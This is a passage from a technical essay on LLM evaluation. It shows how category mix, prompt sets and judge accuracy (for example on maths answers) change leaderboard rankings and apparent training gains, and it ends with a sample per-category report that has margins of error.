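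The Spearman correlation hardly registers such a move. For $n$ models, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If MiniMax-M1 moves from 19th to first among 53 models and the 18 models above it each drop one place, the squared differences add up to 18² + 18, or 342. The correlation is then 0.986, although the top model has changed.

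The agreement is much weaker among the best models. Eight models were in the top ten for both maths and creative writing in November 2026, but the correlation between their ranks in the two categories was −0.02, so their order in maths did not predict their order in creative writing. For the 11 models in the top fifteen for both, the correlation was 0.51. Random error explains part of this disagreement, since many of the gaps between models are smaller than their likely margins of error.

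A company can use almost any of these rankings to choose between a leading model and a much weaker one, but to choose between two leading models it needs the ranking for its own kind of work, with margins of error.

### Different prompts, opponents and dates

On a live leaderboard, a model's rank may differ between categories for reasons other than skill. In 2024, Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* argued that Arena is not a controlled experiment and that its rankings largely reflect style and willingness to comply. OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini had just come close to the top of the ranking. In matchups with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini often gave neatly formatted lists, while Claude refused some requests. If voters care more about formatting in one category than in another, a model can rank differently in the two even if it is equally capable in both.

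According to the same article, Arena's "hard" category may contain prompts that look hard rather than prompts that are hard for current models. The maths category has a similar problem because it includes both simple sums and competition problems. When two models can both do the simple sums, they will often tie, or one will win by chance, which pulls their scores together. A model that happens to receive more of the difficult problems has more chances to do better or worse than its opponents.

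Some visitors also repeat questions known to confuse chatbots. The 2025 data include 205 versions of "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?" A developer could train a model on a famous question like this and gain votes without making it better at counting the letters in any other word.

Visitors' questions can also change over time within a category. A model that left Arena in 2024 keeps its votes from the maths questions of that time. Its maths score appears next to that of a 2026 model that answered different questions, and the two are linked only through other models. Separating the votes by category therefore reduces the effect of a changing mix but doesn't remove it.

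These problems matter less for a gap that persists for months, as o1-mini's has, than for one that appears in a single week's ranking. Arena has published the full history of its rankings, including those for each category, so anyone can check whether a model's lead in maths lasts. But researchers would need to give both models the same prompts to tell whether the lead comes from skill or from the prompts the leading model happened to receive.

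## Training methods and models whose gains depend on the test set

Even when every model answers the same prompts, a training method can appear to help on one test set but not on another, or to help by different amounts. The cases below all had results that differed between test sets, so they show that this happens but not how often.

### An 8B model that beat a 70B model

SimPO is a training method that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes a model more likely to give the preferred one. In 2024 its developers applied it to the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2 the resulting model beat Llama 3 70B, which is almost nine times as large and had just come close to the top of Arena. On two other test sets it lost, as these scores from Lin and colleagues show:

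| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 22.9 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Llama 3 8B with SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 33.2 | 41.1 | 60.4 |

Lin and colleagues concluded that AlpacaEval underrates the 70B model, partly because of its choice of tasks and partly because of its instructions to the judge. On WildBench, the SimPO model did about as well as the 70B model on information-seeking and creative tasks, but worse overall. More than half of AlpacaEval is information seeking, while Arena-Hard is mostly coding, so each test set's mix of tasks favours the model that won on it.

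The mix can't explain the whole reversal, though. A model's overall lead can't exceed its largest lead in any single category, and the SimPO model only ties in its best categories. AlpacaEval's mix could therefore have erased the 70B model's lead, but it couldn't have given the SimPO model a 10-point lead.

Part of the remaining difference may come from how easy AlpacaEval's prompts are. When both models give the correct capital of Australia, the judge has to choose on style, which training on preferred answers is likely to improve. The judging also differs, since AlpacaEval's judge picks a winner immediately, while WildBench's first writes an analysis based on a checklist. The checklists alone probably don't explain much, because removing them lowered the correlation between WildBench's scores and Arena's only from 0.925 to 0.905. Length is also an unlikely cause, because the SimPO model's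 lead is larger with length control than without it.

WildBench's direct comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo support the view that AlpacaEval underrates the larger 70B model. On WildBench's scale, where 50 is an even match, the SimPO model scores 39 and the 70B model 41. On AlpacaEval, against an earlier GPT-4 Turbo, their raw win rates are 41% and 33%. The 70B model does much worse on AlpacaEval than on WildBench, while the SimPO model does about equally well on both.

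SimPO raised the 8B model's WildBench scores in all five categories, not just writing, and left the model's relative strengths and weaknesses much the same.

### A model that grades its own answers

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Llama 2 70B on its own judgments. In the first round, they fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each of the next two rounds, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and rated them from 0 to 5. The researchers paired the best answer with the worst and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

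| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench, writing and knowledge | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| MT-Bench, maths, coding and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench overall | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 60.27% | 59.29% | 57.70% |

The win rate on AlpacaEval doubled, the MT-Bench score rose by 7%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. A reader who saw only one result could conclude that the method was excellent, mildly useful or harmful, depending on the benchmark.

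MT-Bench has five categories in the writing and knowledge group and three in the other, so the overall score after round 3 is

$$\frac{5 \times 9.10 + 3 \times 4.17}{8} = 7.25$$

The harder group therefore has a weight of 37.5%. Maths and coding make up only 9% of AlpacaEval by Lin and colleagues' count. With that weight for the harder group, the same ratings would give

$$0.91 \times 9.10 + 0.09 \times 4.17 = 8.66$$

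The score would rise by 1.4 points with no change in the model. But the score after round 1 would also rise, to about 8.1, so the measured gain from training would grow only from 0.47 to 0.53 points. In this case the mix affects the score much more than the gain.

The mix would have a larger effect on the gain in AlpacaEval's win rate. Yuan and colleagues found no improvement on maths and logical reasoning, which make up 52 of the 805 instructions by GPT-4's labels. If the win rate on those 52 did not change, the gain on the rest averaged 11.2 points. The overall gain would then be 5.6 points instead of 10.5 on a test set where half the prompts were maths and logic.

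Yuan and colleagues suggest that gains in maths, coding and reasoning were small because the Open Assistant prompts contain few reasoning tasks. The individual MT-Bench categories support this less clearly than the two groups do. Maths and reasoning each rose by 0.45 points from round 1 to round 3, almost as much as writing (0.48). Coding and the humanities rose least, by 0.10 each, though the humanities score was already 9.85 and had little room to rise. Each category has only 20 ratings, so one maths answer that improved from 1 to 10 would raise the maths score by 0.45.

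The fall on GSM8K is also modest, at about 34 of the test's 1,319 questions, and chance could explain part of it. After round 3, the model was still 7 points more accurate than one fine-tuned only on the human-written answers.

Longer answers may have contributed to the AlpacaEval result. The average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and the raw win rates don't correct for length. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred answers from the later rounds. This is some evidence of a real improvement, although people may like longer answers too.

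A later replication found a small gain in maths instead of a fall. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, applied the self-rewarding method to Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds. GSM8K accuracy rose from 53.0% to 55.0%, far less than the AlpacaEval win rate, which rose from 6.0% to 19.7%. Maths may not have fallen because the model was different, or because most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback instead of Open Assistant.

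The same paper reports results that differ between test sets, probably for reasons that have little to do with maths. In the second round of the researchers' own version of the method, Mistral 7B's raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 32.1% to 35.2% and its Arena-Hard score from 14.0 to 15.7, but its MT-Bench score fell from 5.76 to 5.49. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval also fell by 1.5 points. This suggests that the model's answers got longer, which is a likelier explanation for the higher raw win rate than a change in its skills.

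### Choosing the answer that agrees best with the others

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, first improved models' answers without any training. A model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, and a small judge model rates each one, using the others in turn as the reference answer. Minimum Bayes risk decoding then picks the answer with the highest average rating:

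$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} u\big(y, y^{(j)}\big)$$

where $u(y, y^{(j)})$ is the rating of answer $y$ when answer $y^{(j)}$ is the reference. An answer does well if it agrees with most of the others in what the judge considers important.

Using a judge model to choose among 30 answers per prompt raised the AlpacaEval win rates of five Llama models by an average of 3.6 points. Most categories improved, including maths and coding, but the largest gains were in technical writing, creative writing and recommendations. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why maths gained less. A maths answer has to be correct, so few of the 30 may be good, and the judge may also be poor at recognising the good ones.

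Writing 30 answers and comparing them is slow, so the researchers trained models to produce such answers directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on ordinary conversations, then ran three rounds of DPO. In each round, the model wrote 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts, and the answers with the highest and lowest average ratings formed the training pair. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 5.2% to 8.9% for the 7B model and from 8.2% to 15.3% for the 13B model. The gains were again largest in writing. In maths, the 7B model didn't improve and the 13B model got worse.

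Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts, which came from UltraChat, a set of conversations generated with GPT-3.5. They had GPT-4o sort a sample of 1,000 training prompts and all of AlpacaEval into the same ten categories, including these six:

| | Training prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 26.4% | 24.3% |
| Business, technical and scientific writing | 19.0% | 12.7% |
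| Creative writing | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Coding | 6.3% | 6.7% |
| Puzzles and logic | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| Maths | 0.1% | 3.2% |

A 0.1% share means the sample had one maths prompt, which suggests about a dozen among all 12,000 prompts. A model trained on thousands of writing prompts and a dozen maths prompts could easily improve at writing but not at maths.

The shortage of maths prompts is probably not the only cause. Coding made up about the same share of the training prompts as of AlpacaEval, yet it also gained less than writing. Picking the best of 30 answers, which involved no training on these prompts, also favoured writing. A judge that can't tell a right solution from a wrong one would limit the gains in both experiments, even with plenty of maths prompts.

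For anyone relying on AlpacaEval, the bigger problem is that it has so few prompts in the categories the training neglected. Maths and puzzles together make up less than 7% of its instructions, so a method can fail on both and still greatly improve the overall win rate. AlpacaEval also has only about 26 maths questions, too few to show reliably whether the 13B model got worse at maths.

### A small chat model that matched much larger ones

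The DRIFT model, which almost matched GPT-4o on WildBench, has a close parallel. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning before answering everyday prompts. A reward model, which is a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the final answers. The result compares with two leading models of the time as follows:

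| | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-trained 8B model | 50.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 56.5 | 32.1 | 77.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8 | 58.1 | 39.3 | 90.3 |

The 8B model beats both GPT-4o and Claude on WildBench and AlpacaEval but trails them by 9 and 16 points on Arena-Hard 2.0. Bhaskar and colleagues think this is probably because Arena-Hard 2.0 has a high proportion of maths and coding prompts. That explanation fits the GPT-4o result, since the 8B model also beats GPT-4o at creative writing, but it fits the Claude result less well, because Claude is ahead at creative writing too and may be better at hard tasks of any kind.

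The 8B model averages 0.9 points higher than GPT-4o across the four tests, but 0.9 points lower when the creative writing test is excluded. The mix of tasks can therefore also change which model appears stronger when an evaluator averages whole benchmarks, because the choice of benchmarks sets the weight of each skill.

The training prompts may also have helped the model more on some of these tests than on others. Bhaskar and colleagues chose 7,500 prompts from WildChat, the log from which WildBench draws its tasks, over a broader collection with many maths prompts. The model was therefore trained on requests much like those in WildBench and unlike those in Arena-Hard 2.0.

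For each model with the reasoning step, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a matching one without it. In models trained from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (the version before any chat training), the reasoning step added 4.9 points on WildBench and 5.6 on AlpacaEval. It made almost no difference on Arena-Hard 2.0 and lowered the creative writing score by 3.3 points. That drop may be specific to this model, since the other three that they fine-tuned before this training all improved on creative writing.

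They also tested several models that other developers had trained mainly on maths and similar problems, including small versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Their own chat-trained models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average across the same four tests. But the two groups differed in much more than their training prompts, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from maths training.

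### Training on maths, on chat or on both

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of copies of one small base model, Qwen3-4B, trained on 5,000 prompts each. For maths prompts, a program rewarded the model if its final answer was correct, while for chat prompts a reward model scored the whole answer. The reinforcement learning method was the same for both, and some copies had one kind of training after the other. Another copy was trained to imitate 5,000 worked maths solutions.

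| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Imitating maths solutions | 65.8 | 14.8 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Maths | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Chat, then maths | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Maths, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

MATH500 and AIME are sets of competition problems, and AIME is much harder. The maths-trained and chat-trained models score almost the same on MATH500, but are 31 points apart on AlpacaEval and 15 on Arena-Hard. In a weighted average of AIME and AlpacaEval, the maths-trained model would lead only if AIME had more than 92% of the weight. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the chat-trained model scored higher on AIME as well.

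The clearest trade-off appears when maths training follows chat training. Scores rise by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.5 on AIME, while the AlpacaEval win rate falls by 9. The Arena-Hard score barely changes. A developer who checked only maths problems and Arena-Hard would consider the extra training harmless or slightly useful, but would probably reject it after checking AlpacaEval.

Arena-Hard's focus on coding may explain why it doesn't show the loss, since the model's scores on two coding tests also changed by less than 2 points. The loss seems to come from the narrow range of prompts rather than from rewarding correct answers. When Yin and colleagues trained the model on checkable questions from many subjects, instead of only maths, after the chat training, its AlpacaEval win rate fell by only 0.8 points.

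The size of these differences depends on the judge. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B as the judge for the scores in the table. When they rejudged three of the models with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the order stayed the same, but the chat-trained model's lead over the maths-trained one shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. A 9-point loss on AlpacaEval might also be much smaller with another judge.

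Maths training can also improve chat scores. Starting from the base model, reinforcement learning on maths alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%. Imitating maths solutions nearly doubled the AIME score but left both chat scores almost unchanged. It also lowered the score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, from 43.4% to 10.1%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so many of the model's responses probably contained no usable answer, which may also explain the fall on MATH500.

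*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports a similar difference across many models. Models trained on maths by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained by imitation often lost some. A company checking whether a maths-trained model has become worse at chat therefore needs to know how the developer trained it and what the prompts were about.

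The chat-trained Qwen model also complicates Wu and colleagues' explanation that a lack of maths prompts held back their models. It trained on open-ended UltraFeedback prompts without reference answers, yet gained 7.6 points on MATH500. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may partly recognise correct reasoning. Qwen3 may also have learned much more maths than Llama 2 before this training, so that almost any reinforcement learning would bring out that knowledge.

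Developers of reasoning models often train on both reasoning and non-reasoning prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes reinforcement learning followed by fine-tuning on both kinds of data, with the non-reasoning data included so that the model would also write well. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the best training method depends on the test. Training on maths and then chat gives the highest MATH500 score in their table, but training on chat alone scores 12 points higher than that on AlpacaEval, and the two methods are less than a point apart on Arena-Hard.

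## How reliably answers to maths and reasoning prompts are judged

Yin and colleagues changed the judge and found that the size of a model's lead depends on the judge as well as on the models. If the judge makes more mistakes in maths than in writing, adding maths prompts gives maths more weight in the average and also increases the share of wrong judgements.

The judge may also apply a different standard in each category. The judging prompt in *J-Zero* (2026), a method in which a model sets, solves and judges its own problems, gives separate standards for maths and writing. In maths, the judge must work out the answer itself, and correctness counts most. In writing, it considers whether the answer meets every stated constraint, then its coherence, craft and originality. Arena leaves the standard to its voters, so it can be inferred only from their votes.

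### What Arena's voters reward in maths answers

The researchers behind *Who Defines "Best"?* compared votes with correctness. In Arena's 2025 data, 8,035 prompts had a maths tag, and GPT-5.2 found that 2,773 of them had a definite answer. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash then each marked both answers to these prompts. The two markers agreed on 2,143 prompts:

| Correct answers | Share of prompts | Votes |
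|---|---|---|
| Both | 67% | Voters picked a winner 56% of the time |
| Only one | 23% | Voters picked the correct answer 74% of the time |
| Neither | 10% | |

Voters care about correctness. When both answers were right, they declined to pick a winner 44% of the time, compared with 27.5% across all Arena prompts. But pairs with only one right answer are uncommon and produced at most about 490 clear wins, while pairs with two right answers produced about 800. Most votes that picked a winner on these maths prompts were therefore based on something other than the final answer.

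When voters chose a wrong answer, the problem often involved a complicated formula or a precise calculation, such as a discount, a tax or a square root, which few people check by hand before voting.

To see what else won votes, the researchers had GPT-5.2 tag each answer for six style traits. Among winning answers, 50% were concise, 48% gave extra explanation and 39% had a clear structure such as steps or a table. Conciseness and extra explanation are nearly opposites, so no single style wins. Without the same percentages for losing answers, it is unclear whether these traits helped an answer win or are simply common.

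When both answers were right and voters still chose one, the two answers shared fewer traits than randomly paired answers (an average overlap of 0.3 against 0.5, where 1 means identical traits). This is consistent with style deciding the vote. However, GPT-5.2 tagged the two answers side by side, which may have skewed its tags towards their differences.

The study's main weakness is that it used language models to mark the answers. Two models can make the same mistake, so some of the voters' apparent errors may have been good choices. If the markers had swapped the right and wrong answers in 10% of the pairs with one right answer, the voters' true accuracy would be 80% instead of 74%. But the 630 prompts on which the markers disagreed were probably harder than the rest, and voters may have done worse on those.

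### Early model judges and their answer keys

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 was a poor judge of maths answers. They showed it answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B to ten maths questions, with each pair in both orders. With the default instructions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgments. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it.

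Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before judging reduced the failures from 14 to 6, although it sometimes copied a mistake from the answers. Having it first write a solution without seeing the answers, then judge with that solution as a reference, reduced them to 3. The fall from 14 is too large to be chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could be chance.

Across all MT-Bench categories, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where both picked a winner, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. Maths makes up an eighth of MT-Bench, so a judge can have high overall agreement and still be unreliable on maths answers.

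MT-Bench used GPT-4's own solutions as reference answers for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked these 40 references and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer is 0, on the grounds that the points do not form a triangle, but the area is 3. A judge relying on this reference could mark down a model that answered correctly.

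Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references and wrote 160 new finance questions, most of which require some calculation. Human annotators marked six models' answers, and the researchers tested how well model judges agreed with them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1-p_o}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. These are the results for GPT-4o when it had to choose between a right and a wrong answer:

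| Reference given to the judge | All questions | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written answer | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own answers helped as references only on questions it could solve, while human-written references helped most on the questions it couldn't. Whether a reference was correct mattered more than who wrote it, since GPT-4o answers that humans had verified worked nearly as well as human-written ones. On questions GPT-4o could solve, a deliberately wrong reference reduced kappa to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference.

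### How accurate recent judges are

*JudgeBench* (2024) measures judge accuracy by category. It has 350 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to a difficult question. Every judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if it contradicts itself, so random guessing would score about 25%. The results include reasoning models from early 2025:

| Judge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Knowledge |
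|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 50.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 59.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 67.5% |

Reasoning models judge reasoning and coding answers much better than GPT-4o does, and maths and knowledge answers somewhat better. Part of this advantage comes from the test's design. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and the researchers kept only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which makes the pairs especially hard for GPT-4o to judge. The test has only 56 maths pairs, so GPT-4o's 75% accuracy on them has a standard error of about 6 points.

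Even small models can now judge many maths answers well. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B on RewardBench, an older set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. RewardBench's reasoning category contains correct and incorrect maths solutions and code.

| Qwen3-4B as judge | Ordinary chat | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
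| Immediate verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 77.1% |
| With a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1% | 70.3% | 85.7% |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 96.1% | 78.8% | 96.1% |

Letting the model reason before its verdict improved its maths and code judgments by 19 points, more than twice as much as giving it a reference answer did. The 96% may be too high, because developers often train models on the collection that supplied the maths solutions, as JudgeBench points out.

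*SLMJury* (2026) found similar accuracy in a test of small judge models. The best judged maths answers correctly about 92–98% of the time, but scored below 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Qwen2.5-7B had the widest gap, with 97.5% on school maths problems and 55.4% on HellaSwag. In this test, however, reasoning at length often made maths judgments worse. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH problems fell from 91% to 80%. Jayarao and colleagues used newer models already trained to reason, which may explain part of the difference. But *SLMJury* also found small losses in maths accuracy for Qwen3-4B, so the effect probably depends on the task as well.

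The most recent results come from *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which tested whether judges could classify answers as accurate, though not specifically in maths. GLM-5.3, a 2026 model, judged 96.7% of all items correctly but only 62.3% of the ambiguous ones, which accounted for 106 of its 121 errors.

Judges are also inconsistent. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same pair, and on one reasoning task the figure was 56%. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary pairs should be more consistent. The study included only three maths questions and three reasoning questions, too few to establish which category is judged least consistently.

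Current judges have largely closed the gap that Zheng and colleagues found, at least for maths problems that have a clear answer and that the judge can solve itself. They now err more often when the better answer is less obvious.

### How judging errors move the crossover share

Suppose model B is right on 80% of maths prompts and model A on 60%, while A leads by 6 points on writing. A lead here is the percentage of comparisons that a model wins minus the percentage it loses. If the models' errors are independent, the maths prompts divide as follows:

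| | Share of maths prompts |
|---|---|
| Only B is right | 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% |
| Only A is right | 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% |
| Both are right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% |
| Neither is right | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% |

A perfect judge who declares a tie in the last two cases gives B a lead of 32 − 12, or 20 points. Now let the judge pick the right answer with probability $q$ when only one is right, and otherwise pick the wrong one. B's measured lead becomes

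$$(2q - 1)(p_B - p_A)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the models' accuracies. At Arena voters' 74%, the lead is 0.48 × 20, or 9.6 points. More than half of B's advantage has disappeared.

By the crossover formula, the models should tie when 6 / (6 + 20), or 23%, of the prompts are maths. With this judge, which is 74% accurate, they tie at 6 / (6 + 9.6), or 38%. If 30% of the prompts are maths, B leads by 1.8 points under a perfect judge, but A leads by 1.3 under this one.

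| Judge picks the right answer | B's measured lead in maths | Crossover share |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 9.6 | 38% |
| 87.5% | 15.0 | 29% |
| 96% | 18.4 | 25% |
| 100% | 20.0 | 23% |

The calculation holds whether or not the models' errors are independent, because the share of prompts that only B gets right is always 20 points higher than the share that only A gets right. A win rate that leaves out ties does depend on how often the models fail on the same problems. If their errors are independent, B's win rate would be 73% with a perfect judge and 61% with the judge that is right 74% of the time.

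Ties also affect the result. *Who Defines "Best"?* does not separate the other 26% of votes into ties and votes for the wrong answer. If they were all ties, B's measured lead would be 0.74 × 20, or 14.8 points, and the crossover share would be 29%.

The formula also assumes that votes split evenly when both answers are right. Voters pick a winner in 56% of these cases, or 27% of all maths prompts in the example. If 60% of those votes went to A for its style, B's lead would fall from 9.6 points to about 4. If 68% went to A, the lead would disappear, even though B is right far more often.

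Finally, the judge must be equally good at recognising a right answer from either model. Krumdick and colleagues showed that judges do worst on questions they can't answer, and these may be the ones that only the stronger model solves. Suppose B is the stronger model, and a judge picks the right answer in 65% of the cases where only B is correct and in 98% of the easier cases where only A is. The judge's average accuracy is still 74%, but A now leads in maths by 2 points.

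An equal loss of accuracy in every category would not move the crossover share, because both gaps would shrink in the same proportion. With Arena's voters, maths gaps may shrink more than writing gaps, because voters can miss the right answer to a maths prompt, whereas writing prompts don't have one. With a current model judge, writing gaps could shrink more. If Qwen3-4B's accuracy on hard chat prompts (79%) applied to A's 6-point lead and its accuracy on reasoning prompts (96%) applied to maths, the models would tie at a maths share of only 16%.

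Votes alone can't reveal such a difference. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a sensitivity $\gamma_k$ for each judge $k$ to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k (s_i - s_j)\big)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the models' strengths. A judge with a sensitivity near zero is almost guessing. In simulations, rankings that ignored these differences became more confidently wrong as the number of comparisons grew. Their method can identify weak judges by comparing several judges on the same set of models, but the votes determine only the product of sensitivity and strength gap. If a whole crowd of voters is less sensitive in maths, its votes look the same as if the models were closer in maths. An evaluator needs some answers of known correctness to tell these cases apart.

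With such a sample, the evaluator can estimate $q$ and divide the measured lead by $2q - 1$. At 74% accuracy, this restores the 20-point lead but roughly doubles its margin of error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a similar correction for judges that mark one answer at a time. This correction uses the rates at which a judge accepts right and wrong answers, and can allow for different rates in different groups of answers.

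### What each remedy loses

Exact answer checking compares the final answer with an answer key, so neither style nor the judge's mathematical ability affects the result. But only 35% of Arena's maths prompts have a definite answer. Restricting the category to those prompts would change the mix of maths tasks by leaving out requests for explanations and proofs.

Programs also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had trouble with rounding, units and long answers, and eventually used manual checks for every maths example. JudgeBench had GPT-4o-mini check each solution as well, and dropped those on which the model and the program disagreed. Inspection showed that formatting had caused the disagreements.

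A correct final answer can also follow from faulty reasoning, which matters to a student who wants to learn the method. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses five model judges, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of error in the steps. It reports near-perfect agreement with human markers on final answers and strong agreement on the steps, although the judges still missed some subtle errors.

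**Reference answers** let a judge accept different wording and assess the explanation too. However, people have to write or verify them, and the judge can still be too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that relied on references for open-ended factual questions wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers but wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. This probably matters less in maths, where a problem often has one answer, but it could affect reasoning prompts with several good solutions. A judge that rejected a tenth of correct answers would score models A and B at 54% and 72%, reducing the gap from 20 points to 18.

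Scoring correctness and preference separately keeps a clear explanation from making up for a wrong answer. Separate scores would have shown that MiniMax-M1 was first in maths by votes but fourth by accuracy. The evaluator still needs a reliable way to mark correctness, and now has two rankings instead of one. To combine them, the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give a better explanation relative to a right answer.

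The preference score also covers fewer prompts if it includes only those that both models answered correctly. For A and B, that is 48% of the maths prompts, probably the easier ones. Another pair of models would both be correct on a different set of prompts, so their preference scores would not be directly comparable with those of A and B.

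## What a per-category report should show

Scoring correctness and preference separately makes maths results easier to interpret. Readers also need to know how much maths counted towards the total and how much each score could have varied by chance. An evaluator can report this in two tables, one showing the results for each category and the other showing the totals and the weights used to calculate them.

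### A sample report for two models

Suppose an evaluator gives two models, A and B, the same 2,000 prompts. A judge compares each answer with a reference model's answer, and a win scores 100 points, a tie 50 and a loss 0. The figures after the ± signs are 95% margins of error (1.96 standard errors).

| Category | Prompts | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 400 | 62 ± 4.4 | 54 ± 4.4 | 8 ± 4.4 |
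| General questions | 400 | 57 ± 4.4 | 54 ± 4.4 | 3 ± 4.4 |
| Coding | 400 | 52 ± 4.4 | 53 ± 4.4 | −1 ± 4.4 |
| Maths | 600 | 44 ± 3.6 | 58 ± 3.6 | −14 ± 3.6 |
| Reasoning | 200 | 50 ± 6.2 | 54 ± 6.2 | −4 ± 6.2 |

Much of this layout follows Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who recommends giving the number of questions, a standard error for each score, and a separate error for the gap between two models. Because A and B answered the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract B's score from A's on each prompt and calculate the error from these paired differences:

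$$\text{SE} = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of prompts. In the sample report, each model's scores have a standard deviation of 45 points. The two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, because a prompt that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. The differences then also have a standard deviation of 45 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the margins on A's leads would be 41% wider.

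Miller compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval, a coding test, and by 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. Only Galleon's lead on MATH exceeds its margin of error, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the three tests. HumanEval has only 164 questions. MGSM has 2,500, but these are 250 problems in ten versions each, and a model that fails a problem in French will often fail it in German too. When Miller treated each problem's translations as one cluster in real MGSM results, the standard error nearly doubled. In a chat evaluation, the turns of one conversation form a similar cluster.

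The second table gives the totals under three sets of weights, including a target mix based on what the evaluator expects the chatbot's users to ask.

| | Writing | General | Coding | Maths | Reasoning | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-weighted | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 52.4 | 55.0 | −2.6 ± 2.0 |
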